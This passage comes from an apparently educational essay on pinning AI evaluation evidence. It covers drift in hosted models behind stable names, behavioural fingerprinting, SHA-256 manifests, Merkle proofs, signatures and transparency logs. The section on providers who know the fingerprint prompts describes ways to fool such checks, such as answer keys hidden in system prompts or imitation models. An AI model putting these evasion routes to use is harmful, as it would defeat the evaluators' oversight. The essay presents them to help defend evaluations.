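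The developer might object that it chose the 20% figure with release 1.0 in mind, and that the same percentage is a stricter limit on an easier test. This could be a fair argument for revising the threshold, but someone would have to make it openly and explain what the new figure should be. The original commitment didn't name a release. If it had named release 1.0, M would still be under the limit, but only on a test now known to be faulty.

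The new score needs checking too. A rise of 13 points is slightly more than any of the 19 agents gained on Terminal-Bench, where the weakest agents' scores fell. Someone should read the transcripts of the newly solved tasks in case the new grader is too lenient. M is also only four tasks over the threshold and might score 39 on another run. But these doubts would not justify relying on the 9% again.

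A reviewer who checked every digest in the old case would find no problem, because nothing in the folder mentions release 1.1. To learn about it, they would have to look up the benchmark's current release or hear about it from someone who had.

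## What does a test result refer to when the model is hosted by its provider?

Most people who test commercial models never get the weight file, so they can't check its digest. They send requests to an API using a model name such as "gpt-4o", and the provider decides what runs behind that name. A report can therefore give the correct name, even one that includes a date, and still leave readers unsure which system was tested.

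### Behind the name

The weights are one layer of a hosted system. A system prompt usually goes before the user's message and gives the model standing instructions. Filters block some requests, and retrieval software may add documents. Settings such as temperature control how randomly the model picks its words. The model runs on serving software and hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call the whole combination a configuration. Providers update its layers on their own schedules, often without changing the public name.

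Problems have occurred in several of these layers. In April 2025 a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. It also cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

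Users can't see all the text that reaches the model. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent one short question to many models through OpenRouter, a gateway to models at many hosts. The question came to 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. Grok's count included the same number of extra tokens on every message, and most of them came from a cache, so somebody was adding a fixed block of text. Parikh could not read the text or tell whether Grok's developer or OpenRouter had added it.

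### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis describe the link between a name and a system as a mapping, which they call a resolution:

r: I → S ∪ {⊥}

I is the set of identifiers, S is the set of configurations that matter for the kind of claim being made, and ⊥ means that the identifier does not resolve to any configuration. Resolution is stable for an identifier i over a context C, such as a period of time, a region or a group of users, if i resolves to the same configuration on every occasion within C. The name "gpt-4o" might be stable for one customer over an afternoon but unstable over a month.

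A claim is *bound* if its identifier leads to an actual configuration and is stable throughout the context in which people will use the claim, and *unbound* otherwise. An unbound claim may still be true of the tested system, but later readers can't identify that system from the name. Anyone who claims that "Model M solves fewer than 20% of the tasks" is therefore asserting both that the developer tested a configuration that scored below 20% and that people who use "M" today reach that configuration.

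On a strict reading of this definition, replacing a broken server would unbind every claim about the model, because a configuration includes hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis soften this by counting a resolution as unstable only if the configurations are "materially different", but which differences are material depends on the claim. A new misuse filter could easily change M's score on hazardous tasks, whereas a new server probably wouldn't. Whoever writes an assurance case has to state which layers the claim depends on, because a reader can't work that out from the definition.

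### Replication, audits and other hosts

Ristea and Mavroudis discuss three situations in which people reuse an old result, the first of which is replication. They argue that if a model's name always refers to the same system, a failed replication means that the original result was wrong or that the two teams used different methods. Otherwise, the replication may have failed because the system changed.

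Results can also differ by chance, even when the system has not changed. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) sent the same 100 requests to one dated model version ten times over two days, each asking the model to rank ten candidates. Between two runs on the same day, the full ranking typically matched for about 80% of requests, and the figure for runs on different days was practically the same. One known cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. Anyone repeating a test therefore needs to allow a margin for this noise before attributing a different result to the method or the provider.

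The second situation is auditing a model over time. An auditor often tests a model before its release, then needs to know whether the public version is the same one and when that stops being true. An auditor who has only the model's name must either retest on a fixed schedule or treat the current system as unaudited. Regulators in several jurisdictions took action after reports emerged in December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which fixed the problem.

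The third is the same model at different hosts. Many companies run models that others developed, and a customer may want to rely on the developer's test results. But a host can serve a quantized copy, whose weights it has rounded to save memory, or a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) covers companies that resell access to well-known models, and reports that a statistical test could tell one reseller's "GPT-5" from the official GPT-5 by its answers on two benchmarks.

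### 69,600 values of one field

OpenAI's older API returns a short string called `system_fingerprint` with each answer. OpenAI says the string identifies the backend configuration, and has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed. If the string tracked changes reliably, quoting it in a test report would largely solve the problem of identifying which system was tested.

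Ristea and Mavroudis checked whether it does. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent 11,600 requests to each of six model names, in groups of 100. They kept the prompt, account, random seed and other settings the same, with the temperature at 0, so any variation in the string had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Distinct values | Share of the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
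| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

The four names with dates are snapshots, which OpenAI documents as fixed versions. Even the one whose string changed least returned 37 values in two months, so nobody could use the string to confirm that they had reached the system described in an old report.

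Ristea and Mavroudis also conclude that the configuration behind each name rotates through many states. Even if it does, this doesn't show that the weights or the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI has never published exactly what the string depends on. If it identifies a group of servers or a software build, a large provider could return hundreds of values while running identical weights. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

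The overlaps between names fit that reading. The undated gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot OpenAI said it pointed to. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no values with any other name. So the string seems to depend partly on the snapshot, as it would if each snapshot had its own weights and ran on many slightly different set-ups.

Zhu and Zhang tested more directly whether the string predicts behaviour. In one day of ranking requests, OpenAI returned 19 different values. Pairs of answers agreed 85.4% of the time when their values matched and 88.4% when the values differed, so a new value did not indicate different behaviour. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, returned a single value all day, which included a build and a date, but its rankings still agreed only 87.9% of the time. These were ranking tasks, however, which might not reveal a change in what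 the model refuses to do.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Outsiders can also compare the model's answers over time instead of relying on the provider's labels. A *behavioural fingerprint* is a statistical record of how a model responds to a fixed set of prompts, and is unrelated to OpenAI's fingerprint field. An outsider collects one at the time of the test, repeats the prompts later, and checks whether the responses differ by more than chance would produce.

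Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this with a prompt consisting of the single letter "x". Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These numbers wobble from one request to the next, so the researchers average each token's value over several requests, both before and after the suspected change. Their statistic is the average gap between the two sets of averages:

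S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of tokens, and the two terms are token i's average log probability in each period. To judge whether S is large, they repeatedly split all the requests at random into two groups and recompute S each time. If few of these values are as large as the original S, the system has probably changed.

The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small models, some changed by as little as one step of further training. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.915, meaning a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one in 91.5% of random pairings. An older method that compares whole answers scored 0.670. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

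Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints (a model at a particular host) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None was on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI, which included gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Both this result and Ristea and Mavroudis's could be right, because the monitoring ended before their survey began and the threshold for flagging a change was high. Still, the lack of flagged changes is some evidence that OpenAI's dated snapshots behave more steadily than their fingerprint strings suggest.

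*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to fingerprint an endpoint from its ordinary text answers, using 800 short requests per fingerprint. Every endpoint provides text answers, but only 23% of those the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In trials on their own server, the researchers detected changes of model family, version, serving software and quantization at the next check. A small change of temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

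An alarm doesn't show which layer changed. When Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a model hosted by Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The system had correctly detected a change, but for most safety claims this would be a false alarm.

### Naming the model

Detecting a change is easier than establishing which model is answering. Parikh attempts the second task with requests such as "Name a bird. Reply with one word only." Models tend to repeat their own unusual choices. For each of 94 models, Parikh counted the answers to each question, and then scored a new set of answers against every model m:

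score(m) = Σ log [ (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V) ]

The method estimates the probability that a model will give a particular answer to a question from three numbers. n is how often the model gave that answer before, N is how many times Parikh had asked it the question, and V is roughly the number of different answers that all the models gave. If N is 8 and V is 20, an answer that a model gave six times has an estimated probability of 0.61 for that model, compared with 0.01 for a model that never gave it. A few answers like that are enough to separate most models. With 40 questions, the method picked the right one of the 94 models 92.5% of the time. Adding a system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

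Parikh then checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they were advertised as. One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4 instead. Two of three replies identified the model as Gemma, and the billed token counts were exactly the same as Gemma's. The host said it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts, and within a week the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter. Another mismatched endpoint, sold as Kimi K2.5, was probably serving the right model with its reasoning mode switched off.

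The 92 matches are weaker evidence than they look. Eighteen of those endpoints gave answers measurably different from those of other hosts of the same model. The method also has to pick from a fixed set of models, so it would identify a model outside that set as the most similar one in it. Because of this risk, *DistDNA* (2026), a paper on a similar technique, recommends obtaining documents or evidence from the weights before accusing a provider.

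Asking a hosted model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that models could name their family and developer but not their size or whether they had been quantized, and that a system prompt could usually make them claim to be something else.

### A provider that knows the questions

If the answers differ by more than chance explains, something in the system has changed, but similar answers show only that the two systems respond alike to those prompts. Parikh lists three ways a provider that knew the prompts could exploit this: send them to the genuine model, hide an answer key in the system prompt, or train a cheaper model to imitate the answers.

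Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts, so that anyone can repeat the check, and keeping a second, changing set secret. If the secret prompts show a change but the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the test. The secret prompts must look like ordinary traffic and come from varied accounts and locations, or the provider could spot them. These measures make cheating harder, but stopping a determined provider would require something inside its servers, such as hardware that signs a record of what is running.

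Ristea and Mavroudis also doubt that existing fingerprints can handle as much variation as they saw at OpenAI, but they didn't test any. The lack of alarms on OpenAI's endpoints in 2025 suggests that a method can learn to ignore an endpoint's normal variation.

A fingerprint can miss a change even when the provider is honest, because its prompts may not trigger the layer that changed. A filter for questions about weapons, for example, would not normally act on the letter "x". Anthropic expected the original safeguards on Fable 5 to affect very little traffic, so a fingerprint made from everyday questions would almost certainly have missed their replacement two days later. For a claim about dangerous capabilities, some of the prompts should resemble the dangerous requests.

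### Dated names and their retirement

Providers promise that some model names will keep referring to the same model. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic told developers that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform and did not change. Zhu and Zhang report that Anthropic now says the weights behind a given name are fixed, but changes to the serving infrastructure can cause "minor differences in observable behavior". The new promise is weaker but clearer, because it specifies which layer stays the same.

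The form of a model's name no longer reliably shows whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. In Anthropic's older scheme, a name without a date was an alias that moved to the newest snapshot, but since Claude Opus 4.6, the company's standard names have had no date. OpenAI offers at least one name that is meant to move. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed "chat-latest" at a new snapshot on 24 November 2026 and will keep updating it regularly.

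Even a fixed model name works only for a limited time. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and that requests to retired models fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1, which has a snapshot date of 5 August 2025, on 5 August 2026. The company says it has historically deprecated most models about a year after release.

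OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that three of the four dated snapshots in the Ristea and Mavroudis survey would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed the fourth for shutdown on 23 October 2026. After January, researchers won't be able to repeat the survey through the standard API, although OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated access to old models.

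Retirement dates also vary by product and host. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but made no change to the API at that time (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate.

In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, a retired model name leads to ⊥, so every claim that depends on it becomes unbound. This is at least easy to notice, because the reader gets an error message instead of answers from a different system. The old transcripts remain readable, but outsiders can't run new tests on the model. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again one day. To reproduce an old test exactly, it would also need the system prompt, filters and serving software used at the time.

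The API can change while the model is still available. Anthropic removed the temperature setting for every model in the API version of 21 October 2026. To repeat an old test of Opus 4.6 at temperature 0, a researcher has to use an earlier version of the API.

Zhu and Zhang want every evaluation to state how firmly it identifies the model. If it gives only a name, they argue, the result describes what the endpoint did during the test. If it names a snapshot pinned by the provider, the weights are fixed too. The firmest level is a model the tester runs, with a digest of the weights and software designed to give repeatable answers. When they tried this last setup, repeated rankings agreed about 99% of the time on a quiet server, but only 89% on a busy one.

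If an outside laboratory tested Model M through the developer's API, its report could give the model name it requested, the model name the API returned, the time of the test, the API version and the settings. The laboratory should also collect a behavioural fingerprint on the same day, because it can't collect one after the developer has changed or retired M.

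## How do content hashes and pinned references fix what is cited?

An outside laboratory can cite a hosted model only by its name and behaviour. The developer of Model M has the files and can cite each one by a hash of its contents. Such a citation is a pinned reference, meaning that it identifies one exact version of the file, even when later versions exist.

### From bytes to digest

Most of the examples below use the hash function SHA-256. It takes a file of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters (digits and the letters a to f). The function first appends padding and the file's length so that the data divides evenly into 512-bit blocks. It then scrambles the blocks in order, using 64 steps for each, and carries the result of one block into the next. The result after the last block is the digest.

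To check a file, a reader runs the same function on their own copy and compares the two digests. This needs no secret key and no help from the author.

A file containing only the word "hello" has a digest that starts with 2cf24dba. If someone adds a line break after the word, the digest starts with 5891b5b5, although the two files look the same in most programs. A reader who finds a mismatch therefore knows that the bytes differ, but not where they differ or whether the difference matters.

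### What an attacker would have to find

There are far more possible files than 256-bit strings, so some files must share a digest. Hash functions are useful because nobody can find such files in practice. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards agency, separates two versions of this requirement:

- *Second-preimage resistance* means that nobody can feasibly take a given file and find a different one with the same digest.
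- *Collision resistance* means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest.

An attacker who wants to replace one particular report has to try about 2²⁵⁶ alternatives, because each has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching its hash. Finding a collision, meaning any two files with the same hash, is much easier because the attacker can compare every file with every other. Among k files there are about k²/2 pairs, so a match becomes likely once k²/2 is close to 2²⁵⁶, at roughly k = 2¹²⁸.

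Finding a second preimage takes slightly less work for long files. NIST subtracts the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks from the exponent. A one-terabyte weight file has 2³⁴ blocks, which lowers the work from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²²² digests. That is still out of reach, since even 2¹²⁸ digests would take about ten trillion years on a machine that computed a billion billion per second.

These figures assume that the attacker has no shortcut. In *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, Wain (2026) constructed messages to match digests chosen in advance, but only for a version of SHA-256 cut from 64 steps to 20. Each message took about eight days on one ten-core computer. Theoretical attacks on up to 47 steps need at least 2²⁴⁰ operations. Wain reports that published collision-type attacks on SHA-256 reach at most 39 steps. These results leave the full 64-step function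 with a good security margin.

### A developer with two reports

Collision resistance matters most when the person supplying the evidence might cheat. Suppose M's developer writes one report saying that M solved 18 tasks and another saying that it solved 44. In each report, the developer picks 128 places where either of two wordings would do. That gives 2¹²⁸ versions of each report and 2²⁵⁶ ways to pair a version of one with a version of the other, so the two versions in at least one pair probably have the same SHA-256 digest.

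If the developer could find that pair, they could submit the report with 18 and let the reviewer record its digest. If M later caused harm, the developer could swap in the other report and claim they had disclosed the 44, and the reviewer's check would pass. An outsider trying to replace an honest developer's report would face the harder second-preimage problem, because the outsider had no influence over the original.

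Finding two files with the same digest, called a collision, is infeasible with SHA-256 but affordable with SHA-1, whose digest has only 160 bits. SHA-1 dates from 1995, and cryptographers announced a serious attack on its collision resistance in 2005. *Autonomous collision attack on OCSP services* (2016) cites a 2012 forecast that a collision would cost $700,000 by 2015 and $173,000 by 2018, and a later estimate of only $75,000 to $120,000. A team that included the Dutch research institute CWI announced the first full collision in February 2017, according to SandboxAQ's *Hash functions*. The team published two different PDF files with the same digest.

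In 2020 Leurent and Peyrin showed in "SHA-1 is a Shambles" that an attacker can choose different beginnings for two files and then compute endings that make their digests equal. A dishonest developer could start with two reports with opposite conclusions and add the computed data where no reader would look.

NIST deprecated SHA-1 for new digital signatures in 2011 and plans to end its remaining uses by 31 December 2030. It will also remove the function from the standard, according to its *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*. NIST accepts that people may still need SHA-1 after 2030 to handle material they protected earlier, which is reasonable because finding a second preimage for SHA-1 is still impractical. If the long addresses of Anthropic's system cards do contain SHA-1 digests, an outsider could not feasibly produce a different card that matches an existing address.

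Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of code, still identifies files and commits (saved states of a project) by SHA-1 in most projects. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) points out that a developer who signs a commit is really signing a SHA-1 digest. Git reduces the danger by checking files for traces of the known collision attacks, but these checks are slow. When Reis (2026) verified the 421,292 objects in Git's own repository for *Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection*, the checks took about 60% of the time.

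They might also miss a new kind of attack. Anyone citing a Git commit as evidence can guard against this by also recording a SHA-256 digest of the files. Similarly, the Bitcoin Core project adds a SHA-512 digest of its files to the message of each commit it signs.

### A manifest for Model M

The developer of Model M has to pin 207 files. A manifest for them could look like this, with invented digests cut to eight characters:

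```
9c41e07b  report-1.2.pdf
51d8aa36  model-m-weights.bin
e7720f9d  system-prompt.txt
08b6c4e1  settings.json
b3395d72  benchmark-1.0-tasks.json
6af01c88  harness.tar
d41b9e50  grader.py
27c8f613  transcripts/001.json
...
f09a3be4  transcripts/200.json
```

The manifest is a file too, so the developer can hash it and put that one digest in the assurance case. If somebody edits transcript 137, it no longer matches its line in the manifest. If they update the line as well, the manifest no longer matches the digest in the case. The report can't quote the manifest's digest, because adding it would change the report, which would change the manifest.

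Someone still has to compare the digests, and a program does this more reliably than a person. *EnvOS* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that operate computers, describes a manifest of 29 pinned files. Before every test run, the harness recomputes all the digests and does not start if any has changed. The paper also has a ledger that links its reported figures to the digests of the files they came from, and a script that recalculates every figure. *SaltBench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-checked software, also stops a run if a checker or a task has changed, and it stores a digest of the transcript with each run.

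Model M's record can't show that the harness loaded the recorded weight file on the day of the run. A harness that hashes the weights as it loads them would fill part of this gap, although outsiders would have to trust that the developer ran the harness unmodified.

*Relic* (2026) applies the idea to the grader. Its evaluation software computes an identifier from the scoring code, so any edit to the code produces a new identifier, and old results keep the identifier of the code that scored them. These identifiers would distinguish M's score of 18 under the faulty grader from its score of 44 under the repaired one.

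### Four transcripts in a tree

A Merkle tree, which hashes digests together in pairs, lets a reader check one transcript without receiving the whole list. Here H is the hash function, t1 to t4 are transcripts, and ‖ means that one digest directly follows the other.

```
                root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
               /                   \
     h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)        h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
       /         \             /         \
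  h1 = H(t1)  h2 = H(t2)  h3 = H(t3)  h4 = H(t4)
```

The developer puts only the root in the assurance case. To prove later that t3 belongs to the set, they send the reader t3 and two digests, h4 and h12. The reader then:

1. hashes t3 to get h3
2. hashes h3 with h4 to get h34
3. hashes h12 with h34 and compares the result with the published root.

Each digest the developer sends is the sibling of one the reader has just computed. A false transcript would pass only if the developer had found a collision somewhere along the path. (Real designs also mark transcripts and inner nodes differently, so that nobody can present a pair of digests as a transcript.)

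The proof needs at most one sibling for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many nodes as the one below, rounded up. For 200 transcripts the counts are 200, 100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, so the reader climbs eight levels. In general, a tree with k levels of pairing has room for 2ᵏ items. Seven levels hold only 128 and eight hold 256, so the maximum number of siblings for n items is

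k = ⌈log₂ n⌉ = ⌈log₂ 200⌉ = 8

where the brackets mean rounding up. When a level has an odd number of nodes, the last node can move up without a partner. In this tree the last eight transcripts need only five siblings, and the other 192 need all eight.

For 200 items, a Merkle tree saves too little space to be worth building, since a proof takes eight SHA-256 digests (256 bytes) and a list of all 200 digests takes only 6,400 bytes. For Anthropic's 133 million contractor exchanges, the list would take over four gigabytes, while a proof for any one exchange would need at most 27 digests. A tree also lets the developer show an auditor one transcript and keep the rest private, but short or predictable items need secret random data added before hashing, or the auditor could guess them from their digests.

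The proof doesn't show whether the developer left anything out. If they ran some tasks twice and put only the worse attempt in the tree, every proof would still be valid.

### Promised and computed identifiers

A digest is one of several ways to name an artifact. The table includes two less familiar schemes, used by Software Heritage (a public archive of source code) and IPFS (a network in which users' computers share files with each other).

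| Identifier | What decides the referent | Can the referent change? |
|---|---|---|
| File path | Whatever is in that place now | Yes, if anyone with access saves over it |
| URL | The owner of the website | Yes, at any time |
| DOI | The publisher, who registers a current address | Yes, if the publisher changes the page or the address |
| Version number | The maintainer's naming rules | Yes, if the maintainer reuses the number |
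| Git tag | The repository's owner, who attaches the tag to a commit | Yes, if the owner moves the tag |
| Git commit | A digest covering the files, earlier history, author, date and message | Only through a collision, usually in SHA-1 |
| Software Heritage identifier | A digest of a file, folder or commit, computed in the same way as Git's | Only through a collision in SHA-1 |
| IPFS content identifier | A digest of the content as IPFS has divided and stored it | Only through a collision in the hash function it specifies |

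The first five are stable only as long as the person or organisation behind each one continues to behave as readers expect. The last three are stable because the identifier is computed from the content, so anyone can recompute it and check that it matches.

A publisher that assigns a DOI to a paper agrees to update the registered address if the paper moves. Klein and Balakireva (2020), in *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web*, requested 10,000 DOIs in four different ways from a computer on Amazon's network. Only 48.3% led to a page all four times. From inside their research institution, which had subscriptions, the figure was 66.9%. An ordinary Chrome browser reached a page for about 88% even from outside, because many publishers' sites respond differently to automated requests. Programs that check thousands of citations in assurance cases also make automated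 requests, so they could fail in the same way. The experiment tested only whether a page loaded, not whether it held the same document as before.

Version numbers are reliable only if maintainers apply their numbering rules consistently. Under semantic versioning, a change that could break other people's work requires a new major version, such as 2.0 after 1.9. The maintainers of MTEB, a large benchmark for models that turn text into numerical representations, say they follow this convention. But in *Maintaining MTEB*, Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) admit that they sometimes included breaking changes in minor releases, which frustrated regular users. Someone who trusted the numbering and upgraded to a new minor release could have unexpectedly got a different result.

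Readers can't tell from a digest alone what a file contains, where to find it, or whether it is newer than another file. An IPFS identifier can lead to a copy, but only while some computer on the network still has one. The same file can also have two IPFS identifiers if two people divided it into pieces of different sizes. This is why the full record for Model M has a title, a version and addresses as well as a digest.

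### What can still go wrong

*The digest may belong to the wrong file.* Git handles very large files poorly, so many projects use an extension that stores a weight file elsewhere and leaves a three-line text file in its place. If the developer copies the project without downloading the large files and then hashes everything, the manifest will contain a valid digest of the text file instead of the weights. A reader can detect the mistake from the file's size, because a weight file can't be 130 bytes. The text file also contains a SHA-256 digest of the real weights, so a careful reader can still identify them. A dataset that consists of web addresses is worse, because a digest of the list fixes only the addresses, and the pages can still change.

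*A pinned file may depend on things that are not pinned.* Docker packs a program and its supporting software into an "image" that runs on other machines. The recipe for an image, called a Dockerfile, often includes instructions such as "install the current version of Python". *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) reports building images twice from each of about 1,100 Dockerfiles. Only 2.7% produced identical images, and for 78.7% the file contents still differed after the researchers standardised the timestamps and ignored the metadata. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) reports a study that rebuilt 5,298 older images and found no set of rules for writing Dockerfiles that would guarantee the same result.

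Many of these differences probably wouldn't affect a test score. But a reader can't know which ones would, so the developer should keep the finished image and pin its digest as well as the recipe's. *SaltBench* pins some of its images this way. Keeping the finished images would also have protected some of the 12 Terminal-Bench tasks that broke when outside software or websites changed, though not any that needed a live website.

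*The bytes may change while the meaning stays the same.* If the developer stores M's result as `{"solved":18,"tasks":200}` and another program resaves it as `{"tasks": 200, "solved": 18}`, the file will have a completely different digest. Opening and resaving a PDF can also change its digest, as can converting a weight file to another format without altering any of the numbers.

The usual remedy is a canonical format, a set of rules that allows only one way of writing a given piece of data. For data like M's result, the rules might put the fields in alphabetical order and remove optional spaces. Two programs that follow the rules will produce the same bytes, and therefore the same digest.

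Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH*, did something similar with "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an AI agent new abilities. They collected 8,414 records of malicious skills from public sources. They used SHA-256 digests to reduce these to 7,562 distinct items, then removed another 23 by standardising the formatting. They also found 34 skills that one source had labelled malicious and another harmless. These conflicts would have been hard to spot in collections that named the same skill differently.

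Standardising can also remove differences that matter. Indentation affects the meaning of a Python program, and one Terminal-Bench grader required a byte-for-byte identical file. It is safer to pin the exact file the harness used and add a digest of the canonical version for comparing copies.

A digest is too short to rebuild a transcript from, so someone must also keep the file. If the developer deletes M's transcripts to save space, the manifest will still list 200 digests, but no one will be able to check the answers. Wang and colleagues ran into the more general problem of missing files when they found that two of their sources had published labels for malicious skills without the skills themselves. They recovered 236 of the skills from copies that the original researchers had kept.

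Archives exist to prevent such losses, but an archive can only promise to preserve a file, and Macgregor and Davidson found that archives can disappear too. Storing copies with more than one organisation is therefore sensible. Digests make this easier because a reader can safely accept a copy from anyone if its digest matches.

### Two benchmarks that pin their releases

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) presents a benchmark of 108 long office and technical tasks for AI agents, such as filing an expenses claim. Live websites change constantly, so its makers built their own versions of 31 sites, including a bank and an email service, and they publish these with the tasks. A release manifest then lists:

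- a tag for the task dataset
- a tag for the code of the websites
- a tag for the code that runs the benchmark
- a manifest of task digests
- the definition of the Ubuntu machine image for each cloud provider.

The results in the paper come from release v2026.06.24. If a task needs correcting, the makers create new tags and a new manifest and leave the old release unchanged. They tell users to compare scores only within one release, and each run records which release it used. If Model M's benchmark had worked this way, the scores of 18 and 44 would have carried different release names from the start.

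The makers call the tags immutable, but Git lets a repository's owner move a tag, so a cautious reader would also record the commits they point to. The task digests give stronger protection.

Two runs of the same release may not be exactly the same test, because the manifest doesn't cover everything. Agents can search the open web, which changes daily. AI models judge work that accounts for 11.53% of the total score, and if a judge is a hosted model, its provider could update it between runs. Both choices are defensible, since open web access makes the tasks more realistic and the makers limited the AI judges to questions that ordinary code couldn't settle.

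RealVuln, a simpler case, measures how well security scanners find flaws in 26 deliberately vulnerable programs, using 796 hand-written labels. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) describes a manifest that records a digest of the label folder, the Git commit of each program, and a digest of the standard prompt for scanners based on language models. Changing any of these changes the manifest.

This is a useful safeguard because Pellew and Raza work for Kolega.Dev, whose scanner ranked first. They disclose this conflict of interest and have published their labels and scoring code. Anyone with a copy of the original manifest can tell whether the company has since altered a label in its own favour.

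The scoring code, however, is not among the three pinned items. It contains rules such as how far off a scanner may be in locating a flaw, which is up to ten lines. The paper links to this code on the repository's main branch, so the linked version changes with every later edit. The choice of formula matters even more. Kolega.Dev's scanner beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 73.0 to 51.7 on the benchmark's main measure, which gives far more weight to finding flaws than to avoiding false alarms. Sonnet wins by 60.9 to 52.4 when the two are weighted equally. Kolega.Dev could therefore reverse the top two places without changing anything in the manifest. An identifier computed from the scoring code, as in *Relic*, would make such a change visible.

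Both schemes also depend on where the reader got the manifest. A maintainer who changes a label can generate a new manifest in seconds and publish it with the changed label, and a newcomer will find that every digest matches. To notice the change, the newcomer needs a digest of the earlier manifest from somewhere the maintainer can't edit, such as another person's records or a signed public log.

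## How can a reader check who produced the evidence, when and from what?

The developer of Model M could invent a report and 200 transcripts, hash them and publish the manifest. Every digest would match, because a digest depends only on a file's contents, not on who made the file, when they made it, or whether a test took place. Signatures, timestamps, public logs and provenance statements can each supply some of this information, but each requires the reader to trust somebody.

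### Signing the manifest

To sign anything, the developer first creates two linked keys. The private key stays secret, and the public key goes to anyone who may want to check a signature. The manifest already contains the digests of all 207 files, so one signature on it covers them all:

σ = Sign(private key, H(manifest))

A reader hashes their own copy of the manifest, then runs a checking function on the digest, σ and the public key. If the check passes, someone with the private key signed exactly this manifest.

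Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves a limit on forgery for records made of several hashed fields and a signature. An outsider's chance of producing a false record that passes the check is at most

k × (chance of finding a collision) + (chance of forging a signature)

where k is the number of fields. With sound algorithms both chances are negligible. But Kao's definition of forgery excludes anything the key holder chose to sign, so a developer who signs an invented score has not forged a record in this sense.

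Readers also need to know whose key it is. Like the manifest's digest, the public key should come from somewhere a forger can't edit, or a certificate authority can vouch for it.

### Fixing the date

The developer can type any date into a report before signing it. To get a date that others can rely on, they send the manifest's digest to a timestamping service, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. The service does not receive the manifest. Readers have to trust the service's clock and signing key.

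A timestamp shows that the manifest existed by a certain time, but the manifest could be much older. If the developer retrained M on 1 June, a timestamp of 20 May would show that the test came before the retraining. A timestamp of 10 June would not show that the test came after the retraining, because the developer might have run the test in May and waited three weeks to request the timestamp. To rule out such a delay, a reviewer could send the developer a random number on the day of the test for the harness to include in its records. Nobody could have created those records before knowing the number.

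### Publishing to a log

A developer could sign and timestamp two different reports and show each reader the more convenient one. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public list whose operator may add entries but never change or remove them. In the simplest design, each new value in the log includes the one before:

ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ entryⱼ)

If the operator alters entry 5, ℓ₅ and every later value change, so anyone who recorded one of the original values can detect the alteration. Larger logs use Merkle trees, which also allow short proofs that the operator has kept all the earlier entries. Web browsers rely on logs like these to catch false website certificates.

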